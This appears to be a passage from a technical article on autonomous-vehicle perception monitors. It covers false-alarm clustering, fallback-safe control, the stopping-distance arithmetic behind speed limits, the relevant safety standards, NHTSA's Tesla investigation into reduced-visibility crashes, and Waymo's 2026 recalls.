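The usual remedy is to respond only when an alarm persists over several scans. But successive scans show nearly the same scene, so false alarms tend to repeat. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. If each instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 360 alarms come in about 72 runs averaging five scans each. The table counts each run as one event.

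| Scans in a row required | False events per hour, independent | False events per hour, clustered | Delay after the first alarm | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 72 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 46 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 10 | practically 0 | 10 | 0.9 s | 12.5 m |

Requiring alarms to persist filters out far fewer false alarms when they are clustered than the independent calculation suggests, and it delays true alarms as much as false ones. The delays in the table are minimums because true alarms can also be intermittent. If the monitor flags 90% of faulty scans independently, getting ten alarms in a row takes about 19 scans on average, or almost two seconds. A rule such as "eight of the last ten" allows for an occasional gap but also lets more false alarms through.

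A fog bank lasts for minutes, so the car loses little by waiting a second to confirm it, but a missed pedestrian leaves no time to wait. How long an alarm must last before the car acts could therefore depend on the response. The car could record the frame at once, slow down after a few scans, and stop immediately only on strong evidence of a perception error in its path.

Even ten false events an hour would be intolerable if each one stopped the car. If a developer accepts one needless stop per 100 hours of driving, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 300 hours of representative driving without a needless stop. The developer would have to repeat the test after any update that changed the monitor's behaviour.

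### The danger of stopping

A car that stops in a traffic lane is an obstacle that other drivers may not expect, and the result can be fatal. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were standing still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops in the published reports, so readers cannot tell from them whether a monitor, a perception error or something else was the cause.

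Stopping can also block traffic when many cars do it at once. During widespread power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). An unusual condition across a whole district can affect every car in a fleet at the same time. If they all stop, they may obstruct an ambulance, even if stopping would be safe for one car alone.

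When an alarm requires the car to stop, it has to carry out a planned manoeuvre that ends somewhere suitable, such as a hard shoulder or a side street. But pulling over takes longer than braking in lane, and the car needs perception to find the shoulder and check that it is empty. If the alarm concerns the camera that watches the shoulder, the car may have no safe way to get there.

### A fallback plan that is always ready

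The vehicle can switch to a safe fallback plan that was kept available before the alarm. Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone developed this idea in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Their controller uses the perception system's estimates in normal operation, but it takes only actions that keep a safe fallback available, and the fallback does not depend on that system. A monitor, calibrated with conformal methods, triggers the fallback when perception errors grow beyond what the controller can tolerate. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway.

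This changes what the monitor has to achieve. It no longer needs to find every error, only those too large for the controller to absorb, and it has to find them while the fallback still works. For a car, the delay before an alarm then limits how fast it may drive. Suppose the fallback is to brake in a straight line at 6 metres per second squared, and an independent sensor has confirmed that the next 60 metres are clear. With a delay *t* between the error and the start of braking, the speed *v* must satisfy

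v·t + v²/12 ≤ 60

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car can travel at up to 90 km/h. If the monitor also waits for ten alarms in a row, the delay grows to 1.2 seconds and the limit falls to 74 km/h. Waiting reduces false alarms, but the car must then keep to the lower limit on every journey.

Computation adds to the delay. The task-aware estimator took an average of 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer, including 0.22 seconds for predicting futures. Its developers expect a faster prediction network to shorten the total considerably.

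The fallback also depends on the second sensor. If fog blinds the camera and shortens the lidar's range, the confirmed 60 metres may shrink to 30 just when the car has to rely on the lidar. A controller of this kind would have to slow the car as the confirmed distance shrinks, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

### Standards

Three standards are relevant to these decisions. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise even though no component has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers autonomous products in general and calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe specific technologies, so the developer has to justify the choice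 of monitor and response.

Hodge and colleagues describe what such an argument requires once a system is in use. Before deployment, the developer needs a strategy for responding to alerts immediately, assessing their impact and correcting the underlying problem. While the system runs, it has to keep checking that it meets its safety requirements and record any violation that would invalidate the safety case. Recording a frame is the weakest response to an alarm, but it can provide evidence that the safety case no longer holds. If a safety case assumes that dense fog is rare on the permitted routes and the vehicles record it every week, the argument has failed, even if no car has crashed.

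### The Tesla investigation

In an investigation of Tesla that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened in 2024, the alleged defect is a failure to recognise conditions that impair the cameras and to warn about them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a "degradation detection system" that Tesla introduced when it began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in 2021. In the nine crashes NHTSA had reviewed, one of them fatal, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

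Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. It believes crashes may have been under-reported for part of the period because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on a human driver, so the main response to an alarm is a warning, which is useful only if it leaves the driver time to act. In its July 2026 request for information, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, to alert the driver after recognising it, and to disengage after the alert. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres every second. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

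The request defines reduced visibility as something the car cannot clear, such as dust or glare, that stops the software from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers remove does not count. A monitor built to this definition would have to track how clear the cameras' view is, which differs from how familiar the images are. How Tesla's system makes its decision is not public, and nothing in the agency's documents identifies it as an OOD detector.

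The analysis appears to still be open. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes it in the present tense.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the software alone has to recognise a hazard and respond to it. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the vehicles wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves open how much each contributed.

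Waymo told the regulator that its cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs in Phoenix in mid-April and drove past them (The American Bazaar, 2026). The company then restricted freeway driving there. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day Waymo suspended freeway driving altogether. On 16 June it began installing software meant to detect and avoid construction zones, and its cars returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), which reproduces the recall summary.

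Closed lanes became a problem again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. That behaviour alone doesn't show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures and signals or recognised them and responded badly.

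Waymo's account of the earlier recall over flooded roads does separate detection from response. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on into it. The car had recognised the hazard but responded too weakly, so a better detector would not have prevented this. Waymo's first remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps, which keeps the cars away from places likely to flood so that they don't have to decide how to respond.
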